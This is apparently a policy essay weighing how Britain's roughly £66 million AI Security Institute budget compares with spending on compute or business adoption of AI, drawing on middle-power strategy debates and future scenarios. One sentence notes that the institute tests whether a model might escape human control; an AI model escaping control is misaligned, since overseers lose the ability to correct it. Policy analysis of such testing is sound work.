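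But these approaches call for some of what the AISI does. Varela Sandoval and colleagues advise aligned countries to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, and specialised countries to trade their skills for guaranteed access to advanced models. Britain could offer testing in such a trade if developers value it enough to guarantee access by contract. A country that buys from several suppliers also has to compare their products. The main conflict is over budgets, because a chip factory or a national supercomputer can absorb almost any sum a government is willing to spend.

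Leicht prefers a different bargain, which he calls compute-for-access. A middle power would help an American developer build a large data centre, ideally one gigawatt within two years, and in return the developer would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The developer would then have its own reasons to lobby against export controls. The economist Cristina Caffarra regards such schemes as a trap. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she argues that Europe would be handing out permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and would become more dependent on the same companies as a result. Her objection has some force, because the owner of a data centre could easily stop using it to serve local customers, even though moving it would be expensive.

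### Putting AI to use

A third group of critics thinks middle powers worry too much about the frontier. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most purposes in manufacturing, health care and shipping, so what matters is how widely people use them. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also say that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead, because they already have working economies and bureaucracies to apply it to.

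Only 12% of Canadian businesses use AI, Outlook India reports, and Canada ranks near the bottom internationally for AI training, literacy and public trust. Small manufacturers will not learn how to use a model from another report on frontier risk.

The RUSI commentary, however, describes safety as "the tracks" on which the use of AI progresses, not as a rival goal, because people will not accept systems they distrust. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that would combine purchasing, defence projects, staff exchanges and testing, with Canada drawing on the AISI's expertise instead of duplicating it. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) warns that without mandatory testing and other safeguards, the more than $6.6 billion Britain plans to spend on autonomous systems by 2030 may undermine the security it is meant to provide.

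This is a good argument for testing in general but a weaker one for the AISI. A hospital wants to know whether a system will read its scans correctly, whereas the AISI mostly examines whether a model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon, or might escape human control. Both require skill in designing tests, but a good result in one does not imply a good result in the other. Canada has had its own AI safety institute since 2024 and still has low public trust, so having one is evidently not enough to reassure people.

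### What the AISI's budget would buy

The AISI's annual budget of about £66 million (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) allows a rough comparison of these options.

Leicht estimates that a frontier project run by allied countries would cost $500 billion over four years and use about three million advanced Nvidia chips. He expects a six-month delay to add at least another $100 billion. Without the delay, the project would cost $125 billion a year, about 1,450 times the AISI's annual budget. That is about $167,000 per chip, including its share of the buildings, electricity and staff, so the AISI's budget for a year would pay for around 500 chips. Chips alone would cost less, but even five times as many would be under 0.1% of what the project needs.

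The AISI's budget would go further in a more modest scheme. It equals 6% of Canada's £1.1 billion plan for domestic computing power, cited in the RUSI commentary, so it could buy some useful machines for university researchers. It could also support companies, as Britain's Sovereign AI unit does. Bennett School (2026) describes the unit as working like a venture capital firm, with an investment in the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs among its projects. The AISI's budget would add about 13% to the £500 million Britain has set aside for AI firms.

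The cost of adopting AI varies. An equal share of £66 million would come to about £12 for each of Britain's more than five million businesses. If £10,000 were enough to train a small firm's staff and connect a model to its records, the same money would help 6,600 firms, or roughly one in every 800.

| Use | What £66 million would buy | Size of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 500 chips, with their running costs | About 3 million chips for a frontier model |
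| Adoption | Grants of £10,000 for 6,600 firms | Over 5 million businesses |
| Testing | The AISI for a year, with over 100 technical staff | The best-funded institute of its kind |

Testing is the only one of the three in which this sum makes a country a leader. The state also has an economic reason to fund testing, because companies have little reason to pay for independent evidence that the whole country can use. A firm that profits from using AI, by contrast, has a reason to buy AI without a grant.

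But a country can lead in something that does little good. If developers would have found the same flaws without the institute, the 6,600 grants might be worth more. Britain could also fund a smaller institute. CAISI, with about an eighth of the institute's budget, found serious flaws in one of OpenAI's products, so the first few million pounds spent on testing probably do more good than the last few million.

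Skilled people may be scarcer than money. The AISI's hundred or so specialists could instead be helping the health service use AI safely, and a minister who spends a month negotiating access to models has less time for other work. Leicht thinks the AI safety movement has too few capable people to pursue global rules and national strategy at once, and the same applies to governments.

### The facts in dispute

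Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has yet established.

One question is whether the AISI's findings lead developers to do anything they would not have done on their own. Models that the AISI did not test before release offer a comparison. If other testers keep finding serious flaws in them that the AISI normally catches before launch, that will be evidence that its testing makes a difference. If those models turn out to be just as secure, the case for a large testing budget is much weaker.

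The value of a governance niche also depends on how quickly AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil combine these two questions into four possible futures. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the US government has the means and the motive to restrict access. A testing institute abroad might then have few frontier models to test, and a hold on the chip supply chain would be worth far more. If the gap stays small, the RUSI commentary is right that most users can manage without the very best model. Britain's special access would then matter less, because any competent institute could download models almost as good.

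It is also unclear what keeps access open. Leicht would rely on data centres, Varela Sandoval and colleagues on formal agreements, and British ministers on the AISI's skill and their friendship with Washington. In June 2026, Britain's testing and its friendship with Washington were not enough to keep access open. No data-centre deal with a written guarantee has yet been tested against a determined US government.

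The claim that testing makes people more willing to use AI is plausible but unproven, and the RUSI commentary offers no data for it. Researchers could check it by comparing how quickly hospitals or firms adopt systems with and without independent testing. They would have to look at tests of the products people use, since few patients will have heard of the AISI.

Nobody knows whether middle powers would keep cooperating if the United States offered one of them a better deal. The 2027 talks on the Manchester Compact may provide some evidence, and Britain, as host, could well be the country that gets the offer.
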